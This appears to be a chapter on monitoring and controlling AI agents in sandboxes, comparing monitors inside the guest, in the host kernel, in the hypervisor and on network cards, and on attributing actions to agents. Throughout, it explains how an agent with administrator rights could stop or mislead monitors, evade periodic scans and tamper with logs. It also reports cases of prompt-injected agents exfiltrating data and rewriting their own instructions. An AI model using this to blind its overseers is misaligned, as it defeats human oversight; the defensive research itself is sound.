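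### An upload in five steps

Suppose the agent in A3 writes a short Python script that reads a file of customer records from the sandbox's virtual disk and uploads it to the package mirror. In this version of the example, the mirror still accepts uploads.

1. The model requests a command, and the harness passes it to the sandbox.
2. A kernel starts the Python interpreter, which runs the script.
3. The script opens the customer file and reads 4 megabytes of data.
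4. A software library encrypts the data.
5. The script connects to the mirror and sends the encrypted data.

The zone firewall records nothing, because the sandbox and the mirror are both inside the zone. A complete account would include the script, the file and the destination, and link them to the model's request. The model and the harness may run on other servers, so a monitor on server A often has no access to step 1. Research tools such as AgentSight are designed to match a model's requests with their effects on the system.

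### Inside the guest

A guest is the operating system in a virtual machine, together with its programs. A monitor inside the guest, such as an endpoint tool, gets its information from the same kernel that carries out the script's requests. It can record the script's name, the account that ran it, the file's path and the mirror's address. If it also observes calls to the encryption library, it can copy the data before step 4.

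An agent may be able to reach a monitor in this position. If it has administrator rights, as many sandboxed agents do, it can stop the monitor or edit its records. Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), warned that an intruder who takes over such a monitor can blind it or make it report misleading data. If the monitor crashes, the programs it was observing usually keep running without it.

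A monitor inside a sandbox can protect its existing records by sending each one to another computer immediately, but it records nothing after it is stopped. Each sandbox also needs its own copy of the monitor. An endpoint tool that used 100 MiB of memory would need about 98 GiB across 1,000 sandboxes, while Firecracker's own overhead for them would be less than 5 GiB.

### In the host's kernel

On Linux, many monitors use eBPF, the facility through which Cilium installs its network rules. Before eBPF, an administrator could add a monitor as a kernel module, but a fault in a module can crash the whole server. eBPF reduces that danger because the kernel checks each small program before running it and rejects any that might read memory outside its permitted areas or never finish. The kernel then attaches each accepted program to a chosen point and runs it whenever execution reaches that point.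 The program writes its observations to a buffer, and an ordinary program outside the kernel collects them.

What an eBPF program can record depends on where the administrator attaches it.

| Attachment point | When the program runs | What it can record about the upload |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | When a process sends a request to the kernel | The start of Python, the request to open the file and the request to connect |
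| Kernel functions | When the kernel enters or leaves a chosen function | Details such as the number of bytes read, though a new kernel version may change the function |
| Security checks | Just before the kernel permits an action | The file that the kernel is about to open. The program can also refuse the request. |
| Network interfaces | When a packet arrives or leaves | Addresses, ports and packet sizes. The program can also drop the packet. |
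| Functions in ordinary programs and libraries | When a process calls a chosen function | The data before encryption, if the script uses a library that the monitor covers |

If A3 is a container, its processes run as ordinary processes on the host's kernel and send their requests directly to it. One monitor on the host can therefore record steps 2, 3 and 5 for every container on the server. The monitor can match an event to a container by its control group, which the kernel uses to limit the resources of that container's processes. An administrator inside a properly isolated container can't stop a monitor in the host's kernel.

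If A3 is a microVM, the script sends its requests to A3's own kernel. The processor switches directly from the script to that kernel, because passing every request through the host would slow the virtual machine. The host takes part only when the guest needs something from outside, such as a disk block or a network connection. To the host's kernel, the whole sandbox is one process that reads some blocks and later sends about 4 megabytes to the mirror. Even the disk read won't appear if the guest's kernel already has the file in memory.

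gVisor falls between these two cases. The host's kernel receives only the requests that gVisor passes on, so an operator who wants the script's original requests has to collect them from gVisor.

Stronger isolation therefore makes monitoring from the host harder. Moving the twenty sandboxes from containers to microVMs hides their processes and files from the host's eBPF programs. The operator can recover some of that information by running eBPF inside each guest, but an agent with administrator rights there might interfere with it.

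An eBPF monitor can lose events even without an attack, because its buffer has a fixed size and a busy server may fill it faster than the collecting program empties it. The monitor should count dropped events so that an analyst does not mistake a gap in the record for a quiet period.

### In the hypervisor

On Linux, the hypervisor's core is usually part of the host's kernel, so the host and hypervisor positions overlap, but the monitoring methods differ. An eBPF program on the host records the host's events, while virtual machine introspection observes a guest's memory and events from the hypervisor.

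Garfinkel and Rosenblum introduced the term "virtual machine introspection" to address a trade-off in intrusion detection. Moving a monitor from inside a machine to the network made it harder to attack but reduced what it could see. Using the hypervisor could avoid this trade-off because code in the guest can't normally alter the hypervisor, which can read all of the guest's memory and device state and intercept certain operations before they take effect.

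The difficulty is that the hypervisor has no record of the guest's processes or files. It has numbered pages of memory, the contents of the processor's registers, and disk blocks. A guest with 4 GiB of memory has about a million pages of 4 KiB each, and nothing on a page identifies it as part of a Python process. A monitor has to rebuild that information:

1. It obtains a map of the guest's kernel, which gives the locations and layouts of the kernel's main records.
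2. It uses the map to find the list of processes, and follows the links from one entry to the next.
3. Each entry leads to a list of the process's open files and connections, from which the monitor reads file names and network addresses.
4. At each stage it converts the addresses that the guest uses into actual locations in memory, with the help of the guest's own conversion tables.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, monitored a virtual machine from outside by adapting an existing tool for examining crashed Linux systems, which could also examine a running system from inside. They realised that running the tool outside the virtual machine made very little difference, because the hypervisor could present the guest's memory in much the same form.

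In the example, a monitor that examined A3 during the upload could find the Python process, the open customer file and the connection to the mirror. It might also find the records in memory, still unencrypted. A second later, all of these might be gone.

Suppose a monitor scans memory instantaneously every *T* seconds. A process that starts at a random moment and runs for *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *T*, has a *d*/*T* chance of being found. For example, a script that runs for a fifth of a second has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a scan that runs once a second. If an agent ran fifty such scripts, the monitor would find about ten of them.

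The hypervisor can notify the monitor whenever a particular event happens, which removes the gaps between periodic checks but can slow the guest. Livewire used notifications only for events that clearly indicated misuse, such as an attempt to change protected parts of the kernel. Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected that reporting every system call would add a lot of overhead, and proposed a small, safe filter inside the hypervisor, similar to the packet filters that operating systems already had.

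Livewire was tested against publicly available attack programs. One check compared the process list it rebuilt from memory with the list the guest's own tools produced, and a mismatch revealed processes an intruder had hidden. Another made important parts of the guest's kernel read-only from outside, which blocked every kernel backdoor in the tests. The checks that waited for an event caused no measurable slowdown until one occurred, but those that repeatedly scanned memory slowed a file-copying job. The tests showed that introspection could work against ordinary attack tools on one laptop, but they did not include an attacker who had prepared for it.

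### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what a monitor records and what the event means. One of Livewire's checks searched all of the guest's memory for text from known attack programs. Searching for the name of one such program, "adore", caused false alarms because the word also occurs in ordinary text. A search for the same word only in program files had worked well because the location supplied context.

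A kernel map closes part of the gap by letting the monitor interpret bytes as processes and files. The map has to match the guest's exact kernel version, or the monitor will look in the wrong places. This is easier with agent sandboxes because an operator who starts a thousand microVMs with the same kernel needs only one map, and with Firecracker the host supplies the kernel.

The map also describes how the kernel should arrange its records, but an intruder with enough control of the guest may change that arrangement. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore treated everything they read from the guest as potentially misleading. For example, a list whose last entry points back to the first could send a monitor into an endless loop if it doesn't check for this. Some checks still work on an altered kernel, including searches for known byte sequences and limits on the guest's devices.

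A perfect reconstruction could show that a Python script read the customer file and connected to the mirror. The monitor would still need the user's request and the agent's permissions to determine whether the task required this.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum also assumed that a hypervisor is simple enough to build correctly, since research versions needed only about 30,000 lines of code. The attacks on VMware's hypervisors in 2025 showed that this assumption can be wrong.

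### Encrypted memory

A cloud customer may not want the provider to read its virtual machines' memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts that memory with keys that the hypervisor can't obtain. NVIDIA describes a version for containers that treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. Phala, which sells a confidential computing service, says in its *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* that hardware encryption prevents a malicious operator or a compromised host from reading a workload's memory.

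Introspection requires the host to read the guest's memory. Hardware that encrypts this memory can't distinguish a host program detecting an intrusion from one stealing a key, so it has to block both. The hypervisor then receives encrypted data and can't find the process list in it, but it can still measure the guest's network traffic, disk activity and processor use.

Memory encryption protects sandboxes from one another as well as from the operator, so it may be useful even to an operator that runs its own agents on its own servers. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, part of a reference design for agent workspaces, recommends confidential computing for hosts that someone else operates, and as extra containment where an escape from one sandbox would put its neighbours at risk. If the agent in A3 took over server A's hypervisor, encrypted memory would make it much harder for the agent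 to read the other nine sandboxes. The encryption would also prevent the operator from inspecting A3.

The usual alternative is to put the monitor inside the encrypted virtual machine, where it can read everything it needs but the agent may be able to access it. A measured boot, like the one Chandramouli recommends for hypervisors, can show that the machine started with the approved monitor, but not that the monitor is still running properly.

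### On a network card

A DPU has its own processor, memory and operating system, so an intruder who controls the server does not automatically control the card. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) describes a setup for BlueField cards in which the DPU appears to the server as a standard network card. The server cannot access the DPU's management functions, which administrators use over a separate network.

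At its simplest, a DPU monitors packets. It would record that A3 sent about 4 megabytes to the mirror, but it wouldn't record the script or the file. If the virtual switch runs on the host, traffic between A3 and A7 doesn't reach the DPU. An operator can move the switching onto the DPU so that it handles that traffic too.

NVIDIA's DOCA software adds three security tools that the company says work together. Flow lets developers build packet filters and firewalls that run in the card's hardware. Argus reads the server's memory to determine what its programs are doing. Vault checks requests for files on network storage before they reach that storage.

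Argus performs introspection from the card instead of the hypervisor. It reads the server's memory through direct memory access, which bypasses the server's processor, and interprets the result with a profile of the server's kernel. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it can report new processes, open files and TCP connections, and raise an alert if a connection carries more data than a chosen limit. It could therefore record steps 2, 3 and 5. It reads only the kernel's own records, so it would not capture the customer data or the text of the script.

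Argus pauses between scans for a period the operator chooses, so the estimate for short scripts applies here too. This limit follows from the method, although NVIDIA doesn't discuss it in the guide. Argus also has a maximum number of processes, files and threads it can monitor, and sends a message when it reaches any of these maximums.

Some of Argus's most serious alerts concern programs that were not in the container's original image, or that run with unexpected arguments. NVIDIA assumes that containers from the same image should behave alike. That is reasonable for a server that handles requests the same way all day, but an agent may install new packages as part of its task and cause many false alarms. The Python interpreter in the example may be part of the original image, in which case starting it wouldn't trigger an alert about a new program. An alert about its arguments might reveal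 the unfamiliar script, but alerts of this kind could also flag much of the agent's legitimate work.

Argus also depends on the IOMMU setting of the server it monitors, because the IOMMU restricts which memory a device can read and can block the card. NVIDIA's deployment guide for a 2026 version, *DOCA Argus Service*, tells operators of virtualised servers to put the IOMMU in a passthrough mode that gives the card access. On servers without virtual machines, they may switch it off instead. Someone who controls the server might change the setting and restart the server, so an operator should treat a sudden failure to read memory as a possible attack. The guide lists error messages for such failures.

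The guide for version 3.1.0 limited Argus to Linux on x86 processors and listed KVM as the only hypervisor NVIDIA had tested it with. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.0*, the next version added Microsoft's and VMware's hypervisors, support for Kata Containers and early support for Arm processors.

Vault would help if the customer file were on network storage instead of A3's virtual disk. The card presents that storage to the server as a local device, so each request to open, read or write a file passes through the card. Vault adds Argus's information about which process made the request, then allows or refuses the request. The process information could fill a gap in storage records that identify only the server. WWT, a company that builds systems with NVIDIA's products, advises customers to test Vault outside production before using it to control which programs may run.

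### Claims for speed and the links that bypass the card

NVIDIA claims that its DOCA tools detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only products that install nothing on the monitored system, and enforce network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits a second. It also claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass rules enforced on the card. Its announcement does not describe a test behind the 1,000-fold figure. A fair comparison would need to name the competing products, the attacks and the interval between scans.

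The claim about bypassing also applies only to traffic that crosses the card. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, GPUs in one rack exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection between them, and WWT says this traffic does not cross a DPU. Larger installations may link many GPUs over InfiniBand, a fast network that runs through separate ConnectX-9 cards instead of the BlueField-4 card. Argus can still gather some information about InfiniBand traffic from the server's kernel memory.

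NVIDIA has added a control system called Astra that lets the DPU manage the ConnectX-9 cards. The DPU can therefore influence which connections those cards allow even when the data bypasses the DPU, but this does not give the operator a copy of the data.

These links matter little for a sandbox without a GPU. If an agent runs training jobs across several GPUs, a record from the DPU may omit most of the data those jobs move, so the operator also needs the job queue's log.

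### OpenShell and Sentry

In September 2026, NVIDIA combined its agent-monitoring products in the Open Agent Safety Platform. The platform consists of OpenShell, which Red Hat had tested with Kata Containers, and Sentry, a monitor that runs on BlueField-4 cards. Sentry is optional, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four components. Each agent runs in a sandbox whose kernel restricts its files and network access. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks its outgoing requests and keeps the real credentials. A gateway manages many sandboxes and their policies. A policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy could permit something the operator wants to forbid, and gives an example if so.

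The supervisor could stop the upload in step 5. If the operator has configured it to interpret a service's web traffic, it can allow reads from that service and block writes to it, so A3 could download packages from the mirror but not upload files to it. A monitor that receives only encrypted packets cannot tell reads from writes.

Another security company, Trend Micro, objected earlier in 2026 that OpenShell did not inspect messages that agents exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Trend Micro's *What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can't Fix* adds that OpenShell would not stop one compromised agent from misleading others. NVIDIA now lists MCP among the traffic that the supervisor can check, so the first criticism may be out of date. The second is harder to answer, because a misleading message can use a permitted format and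 go to a permitted destination.

Sentry has an unusual position for a network monitor. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD design, the card sits on the path between the agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). It may therefore have access to step 1, which the other monitors in the example usually miss. BusinessToday's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry can inspect an agent's requests and responses, verify its identity and restrict its access to data and tools. To read an encrypted exchange, the card must have the keys or be one end of the connection.

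HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* says Sentry also inspects the agent's reasoning. This could help explain an action, but it isn't enough by itself, since the reasoning monitors Anthropic tested missed the Mythos 5 incident.

NVIDIA says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. That figure presumably measures the card's response after it detects a problem, and detection may take much longer. HotHardware found few details about how the containment works and noted that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted behaviour, since that also depends on the operator's rules and on the monitor detecting a problem.

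Digital Trends reports that NVIDIA also told Reuters the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach if it had been running during OpenAI's evaluation. This is the vendor's claim about a hypothetical installation. The result would have depended on the rules OpenAI chose, especially for services the agents were supposed to use. Independent researchers could test the claim by replaying the recorded actions in a closed copy of the environment and noting which ones the platform stopped under rules written in advance.

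### Comparing the positions

The table follows the same upload. The mirror is on a different machine, so the packets leave server A.

| Position | Program starts | Script reads the file | Script sends the data | Depends on | What could silence or mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the guest | Script name and account | File path | Destination, and possibly the unencrypted contents | The guest's kernel | An agent with administrator rights |
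| Host kernel, A3 as a container | Script name and account | File path | Destination, and possibly the unencrypted contents | The host's kernel | Control of the host, or too many events for the buffer |
| Host kernel, A3 as a microVM | Nothing specific | Disk blocks at most | Destination and size | The host's kernel | Control of the host |
| Hypervisor, with introspection | Process name, if a scan catches it | Open file, if a scan catches it | Destination, and possibly contents still in memory | The hypervisor and a correct kernel map | Memory encryption, an altered guest kernel or control of the hypervisor |
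| DPU, packets only | Nothing | Nothing | Destination and size | The card and its management network | Control of the card, or a link that bypasses it |
| DPU with Argus | Process name, if a scan catches it | Open file, if a scan catches it | Destination and amount of data | The card, the kernel profile and the server's IOMMU setting | Memory encryption, blocked memory access or an altered kernel |

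A monitor is harder to tamper with the farther it is from the agent, although the farthest position is not necessarily the best. An agent that becomes administrator in A3 can stop a monitor there, but it needs another flaw to reach the hypervisor and yet another way to attack the card.

Placing a monitor farther from the agent often also reduces the information it can collect. Suppose A3 uploads 4 megabytes of test results one day, as its task allows, and 4 megabytes of customer records on another. A DPU that records only packets would produce nearly identical entries for the two uploads. A monitor inside the guest could distinguish them by file name.

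What a monitor sees depends more on whether the relevant information reaches it in readable form than on how far it is from the agent. An eBPF program on the host can record a container's activity almost as fully as a monitor inside the container, and an agent confined to the container can't switch the program off. Sentry is on a separate card but may still be able to read the agent's exchange with its model.

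NVIDIA sells DPU cards, so it has a commercial interest in moving monitors onto them, but its workspace design starts with controls outside the virtual machine and then adds more inside. NVIDIA says these inner controls bring protection closer to the tool call, where the operator can control which files an agent reads and which commands it runs. The design treats the inner and outer controls as necessary to each other. It lists DPU functions as an optional future addition and leaves protection against a compromised hypervisor to the hypervisor's provider.

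Operators can also compare records from two positions, as Livewire did with two process lists. Suppose the guest monitor in A3 normally sends a message every ten seconds, but its last message arrived at 14:03. At 14:05, the host records a 4-megabyte transfer to the mirror. The host can't identify the file, but the transfer is suspicious regardless because the guest monitor had stopped reporting.

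The hypervisor can then pause A3, which stops the agent's code and preserves its memory for examination while the other nineteen sandboxes keep running. Garfinkel and Rosenblum recommended a similar response when the monitor itself fails, so that the guest can't continue unobserved. A network monitor can rarely stop just one sandbox, because blocking a shared connection would cut off every machine that uses it.

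## Tracing an action to an agent and judging whether it is abnormal

After pausing A3, the operator has to find out what the upload was for and who is responsible for it. Attribution means linking a recorded action to the agent, task and person responsible. It involves three separate questions:

1. Which workload acted?
2. Which agent and task caused the action?
3. Whose authority did the action use?

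Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to summarise last month's orders. The agent's code runs in A3 and reads a customer database with a key that the database team issued. The workload is A3 and the task is the summary, but the authority could be the manager's or the database team's, depending on how the operator set up the key. If the agent then follows an instruction in a file from another task and uploads the records, that other task is part of the cause, even though A3 did the uploading.

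### A key shared by twenty sandboxes

The quickest way to connect agents to a service is to give them all the same key. If the twenty sandboxes share one key for the customer database, the database's log might contain the entry "14:05, key *agents*, read 4,000 customer records".

This entry isn't enough to identify the workload, because twenty sandboxes share the key at any one time, and a proxy or a reused network address can hide which of them sent the request. If each sandbox lasts twenty seconds and is replaced immediately, 86,400 sandboxes use the key in one day. The entry also has no task number, and the key belongs to a service account, so the log can't show whether the sales manager or somebody else asked for the records.

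NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff of its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), warns that shared credentials create gaps in accountability. A fixed key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program with a copy can use it, and operators often leave copies in configuration files and logs. Running an agent under an employee's account causes a similar problem, since the agent's actions are then logged under the employee's name. According to NIST, this undermines non-repudiation, which means having enough evidence that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it.

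### Short-lived credentials for each workload

A better arrangement gives each sandbox its own credential, which expires within minutes:

1. The management plane creates A3 for task 5120 and registers both with an identity service.
2. Code in A3 requests a credential. A program outside the sandbox checks which workload sent the request, a step known as attestation.
3. The identity service signs a credential that names A3 and expires after, say, five minutes.
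4. A3 presents the credential to the database, which checks the signature and expiry time and records the name.
5. The identity service renews the credential while A3 exists and stops when the management plane deletes it.

SPIFFE is a standard for such workload identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. A workload's identity doesn't show who asked for the work, so the operator also needs a record of delegation. OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation standard, can supply a token that names the person and limits what the agent may do on their behalf.

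| Question | Log with one shared key | Log with a workload credential and a delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Which workload acted? | One of twenty sandboxes | A3 |
| Which agent and task caused it? | Unknown | Task 5120, if the operator includes the number |
| Whose authority did it use? | A service account | The sales manager's, for reading orders |

Code in A3 could still copy a credential and use it elsewhere until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an OAuth extension, reduces this risk by requiring the sender to prove it holds the matching private key. If that key stays outside the sandbox, A3 can't pass a working credential to A7. A3 could still make requests on A7's behalf and put the results in a shared folder, and the database would correctly attribute those requests to A3.

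A person's approval can also be weak evidence of authority. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" by reflex. The log would then record the sales manager's approval of the upload, even if the manager never read the request.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

US guidance on these questions is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) is a concept paper proposing an NCCoE project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It consists largely of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. It also asks how to keep a tamper-proof record of actions and intent, and how to connect an action to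 a person's authorisation.

The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE, SPIRE and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, data and policies as one graph and can update permissions when an event occurs. Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside organisations, where the operator has more control, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide based on working examples in its laboratories. In November 2026, its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and NCCoE was still inviting comments. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead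 of "AI".

NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes one overlay for single agents and another for several agents that work together. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as proposed use cases. The only outline the page offers for download covers predictive systems, such as those that screen job applications. Operators who install agents now can use the existing identity standards but have no finished NIST overlay for agents.

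### AgentSight: from the model's reply to the system call

A credential can identify A3 and its task, but it can't show which of the model's replies led to a particular command. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a monitor that makes this connection. It uses eBPF to copy the agent's exchange with its model at the point where an encryption library has the text in readable form. It also records the processes that the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make. The monitor then looks for three signs that a reply caused an action:

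- Process lineage: the action came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- Timing: it happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- Matching arguments: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Timing is weak evidence of which reply led to an action on a busy server. Suppose each of the ten agents on server A receives a reply every ten seconds, at random moments. For any given action, the chance that at least one of the other nine agents received a reply in the preceding half-second is about 37 per cent. Identifying the responsible reply then depends on lineage and arguments.

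Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In the security case, they asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model then processed the merged events and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated goal.

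The other cases concerned wasted work. A research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and six coding agents delayed one another by competing for locked files. These examples show that the linked record can explain very different problems, but they don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because every case contained a problem.

The test agent, Claude Code, ran on the monitored server. If the harness and the sandbox run on different machines, an operator needs a collector on each and a shared task number to join their records.

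### AgentLoupe: labels that stay on files

AgentSight can fail to trace a delayed action to the agent that caused it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. When the operating system's scheduler starts the script an hour later, AgentSight has no basis for linking it to the agent, because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent and the delay is far longer than half a second.

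AgentLoupe assigns a number to each new prompt and keeps it in the kernel as a label. When a labelled process starts another process, the new one inherits the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the kernel record for that file receives the label, and a process that later opens the file receives it too. Network connections on the machine can also carry labels. An investigator can therefore trace a scheduled script to the prompt that produced it, even if the agent has stopped running.

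In tests of that case, AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and traced the later network connection to the original request. In another test, an agent in one session added a harmful command to a standing instruction file, and an agent in a second session read the file and ran the command. The label on the file connected the two sessions. A note that one agent leaves for another could produce the same kind of trail.

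Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own machine. The table gives the extra time for each task.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, AgentLoupe's test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The original test used three runs of each task with and without the monitor, and the later one averaged five. The tasks and machines differed, and a model's response time varies from run to run, so small differences mean little. The results suggest that either monitor's overhead is acceptable for ordinary coding work, and that AgentLoupe's overhead is higher when a task makes many system calls.

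Labels can also spread too far. If a labelled process changes a settings file that every program reads, almost everything on the machine soon has the label, and the label no longer helps an investigator. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label at each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread.

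*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which follows processes and files without reading the model's traffic. It added 0.2 to 3.5 per cent to running time in the paper's tests. When a child process ends, the monitor also links it to its parent, even without evidence that data passed between them. This deliberately includes too many links, so that a very short process can't break the trail. The trail can connect an action to an agent's activity but not to a particular prompt.

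These labels belong to one kernel, and each microVM in the example has its own kernel, so a label on a file in A3 would not automatically reach A7 through shared storage. The operator would have to store the task number with the file or match the labels with the storage system's access log.

### Containers started by another service

Tracking an agent by its process number can miss work that it delegates, because a monitor attached to one process may not record the other processes which that process starts. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while testing four open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Containers add a second difficulty. When an agent uses Docker, a common container system, to create a container, Docker's background service starts it, so the new processes descend from that service and not from the agent.

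The researchers extended their monitor to follow every new child process and all Docker-related activity on the machine, and report that this covered every combination they tested. Each agent had its own virtual machine, so any container on it was relevant. On a host that runs containers for ten agents, the same method would collect activity from all of their containers without showing which agent requested each one. To trace a container to an agent, the operator would also need Docker's record of each request, with a task number attached.

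An agent's own log may not be reliable evidence of what it did. Most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested kept a simple log file with weak protection, and the researchers tampered with the logs of three of the four. They used the recommended default settings where possible and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. An investigator should therefore compare such a log with records outside the agent's control.

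### ClawLess: rules that depend on earlier actions

Attribution helps after an action, but some sequences of actions are dangerous enough to block in advance. In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent can attack any security mechanism and will eventually become malicious. Their design runs the agent under gVisor and checks its system calls against a policy. A separate program, called a solver, checks whether the policy contradicts basic rules, such as the rule that downloaded scripts may never have more permissions than the agent.

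ClawLess's main addition is that permissions can change with what the agent has already done. A fixed policy that permits an agent to read a secret file and to send data to the internet also permits it to send out the secret. Prohibiting either action altogether would stop many harmless tasks. Lu and colleagues instead write a rule of this form:

Read(secret file) ⇒ □ ¬Write(outside connection)

The square means "at every later moment" and the bent line means "not". An agent may send data out until it reads the file, but not afterwards. The same policy language lets an agent use a credential without reading it.

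In the upload example, such a rule could stop A3 from sending anything to the mirror after it reads the customer records. The monitor wouldn't need a baseline of A3's normal behaviour. But A3 also couldn't request another package from the mirror, which might prevent it from finishing a legitimate task. And if A3 copied the records to a shared folder under a new name, A7 could send them out unless the rule also covered the copy. Labels like those in AgentLoupe could help extend the rule to such copies.

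Lu and colleagues report no measurements of speed or of attacks stopped. They also assume that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws, though they acknowledge that no software or hardware is flawless.

### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

Rules like these cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. To catch others, many monitoring tools learn a baseline of normal behaviour and report departures from it. In interviews for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), experts considered this the most practical way to find unfamiliar threats from AI systems. They also noted that the method's record in cybersecurity is mixed and that a capable AI system might blend in with ordinary activity.

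Agent sandboxes don't do a stable job from which a monitor could learn a baseline. A baseline wide enough to cover all their tasks also permits much harmful activity, while a narrow one flags every new kind of task. A new version of the model can also change the behaviour of all twenty agents overnight. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline to adapt may gradually accept repeated misuse as normal.

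*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) shows why better records may not solve this. It studies attacks in which a misled agent alters its own memory, instructions or settings. The agent often has good reasons to change the same files. If a detector receives only details such as the account, file and type of operation, and these are identical for an attack and a legitimate update, it has to treat the two alike. It then either misses the attack or raises a false alarm about the update.

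In tests with four kinds of agent work, broad detectors flagged much of the legitimate activity, and more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. Using a separate baseline for each kind of work helped only modestly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the operating system recorded enough about the changes, but the detectors lacked the context to judge them.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested ways to find unapproved agents on office computers, rather than harmful acts. Two sets of behavioural rules each flagged four of nine ordinary workloads, including the installation of a software package, and still missed some of the 12 agents. The study's own detector, which also used the identity of the remote service each program contacted, correctly separated the agents from the ordinary workloads. The test was too small to show how accurate the detector would be elsewhere.

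### Ten harmful events in a million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful events are rare. Suppose an installation records a million events a day, ten of them harmful, and its detector detects 90 per cent of harmful events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine correct ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
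- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are true. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, a day's alarms take about 84 hours, or the full working day of ten or eleven people. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add one true alarm but would not reduce the number of false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

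Attributing events to tasks can make the same detector more useful. Suppose the million events come from 1,000 tasks with 1,000 events each, and all ten harmful events belong to one task. An ordinary task then produces one false alarm on average, while the harmful task produces about ten alarms. If the operator investigates only tasks with at least six alarms, they would investigate an ordinary task less than once a day and would almost certainly investigate the harmful one. The operator couldn't group alarms this way if all the tasks shared one identity.

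The calculation is favourable because it assumes that false alarms occur at random. In practice, one unusual but legitimate task may cause dozens of false alarms, and an agent that spreads ten harmful actions over ten tasks would stay below the threshold. Still, some recent experiments support the approach. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), detectors that learned each identity's normal behaviour raised far too many alarms on their own, but became precise when the system gave more weight to rare signals, added up the signals for each identity and connected related identities.

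*ProvAgent* (2026) similarly found that several detectors that analyse chains of system events produced overwhelming numbers of false alarms, while a very strict one missed nearly all the attacks in some tests. Comparing each process with the behaviour expected of its identity reduced the false alarms. Most of those that remained came from different processes making similar system calls. Sandboxes that all run the Python interpreter are also likely to make similar calls.

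### A second model that reads the records

AgentSight and AgentLoupe each pass their linked records to a second language model. This model can compare the actions with the user's request, which a rule about files and addresses cannot do. It might flag an upload of customer records as unnecessary for a sales summary, even if nobody wrote a rule about uploads. It can also turn hundreds of events into a short explanation for an analyst.

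The main drawbacks are the computation required and the delay. Zheng and colleagues run the analysis separately so that it doesn't hold up the agent, but a harmful action may then finish before the analysis does. Long tasks are especially demanding to examine in detail. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) notes that the computation needed by recent methods for tracing an action's causes grows with the length of the record and the number of actions examined. If a task has 200 actions and the model rereads all the earlier ones when it examines each action, it processes about 20,000 action records.

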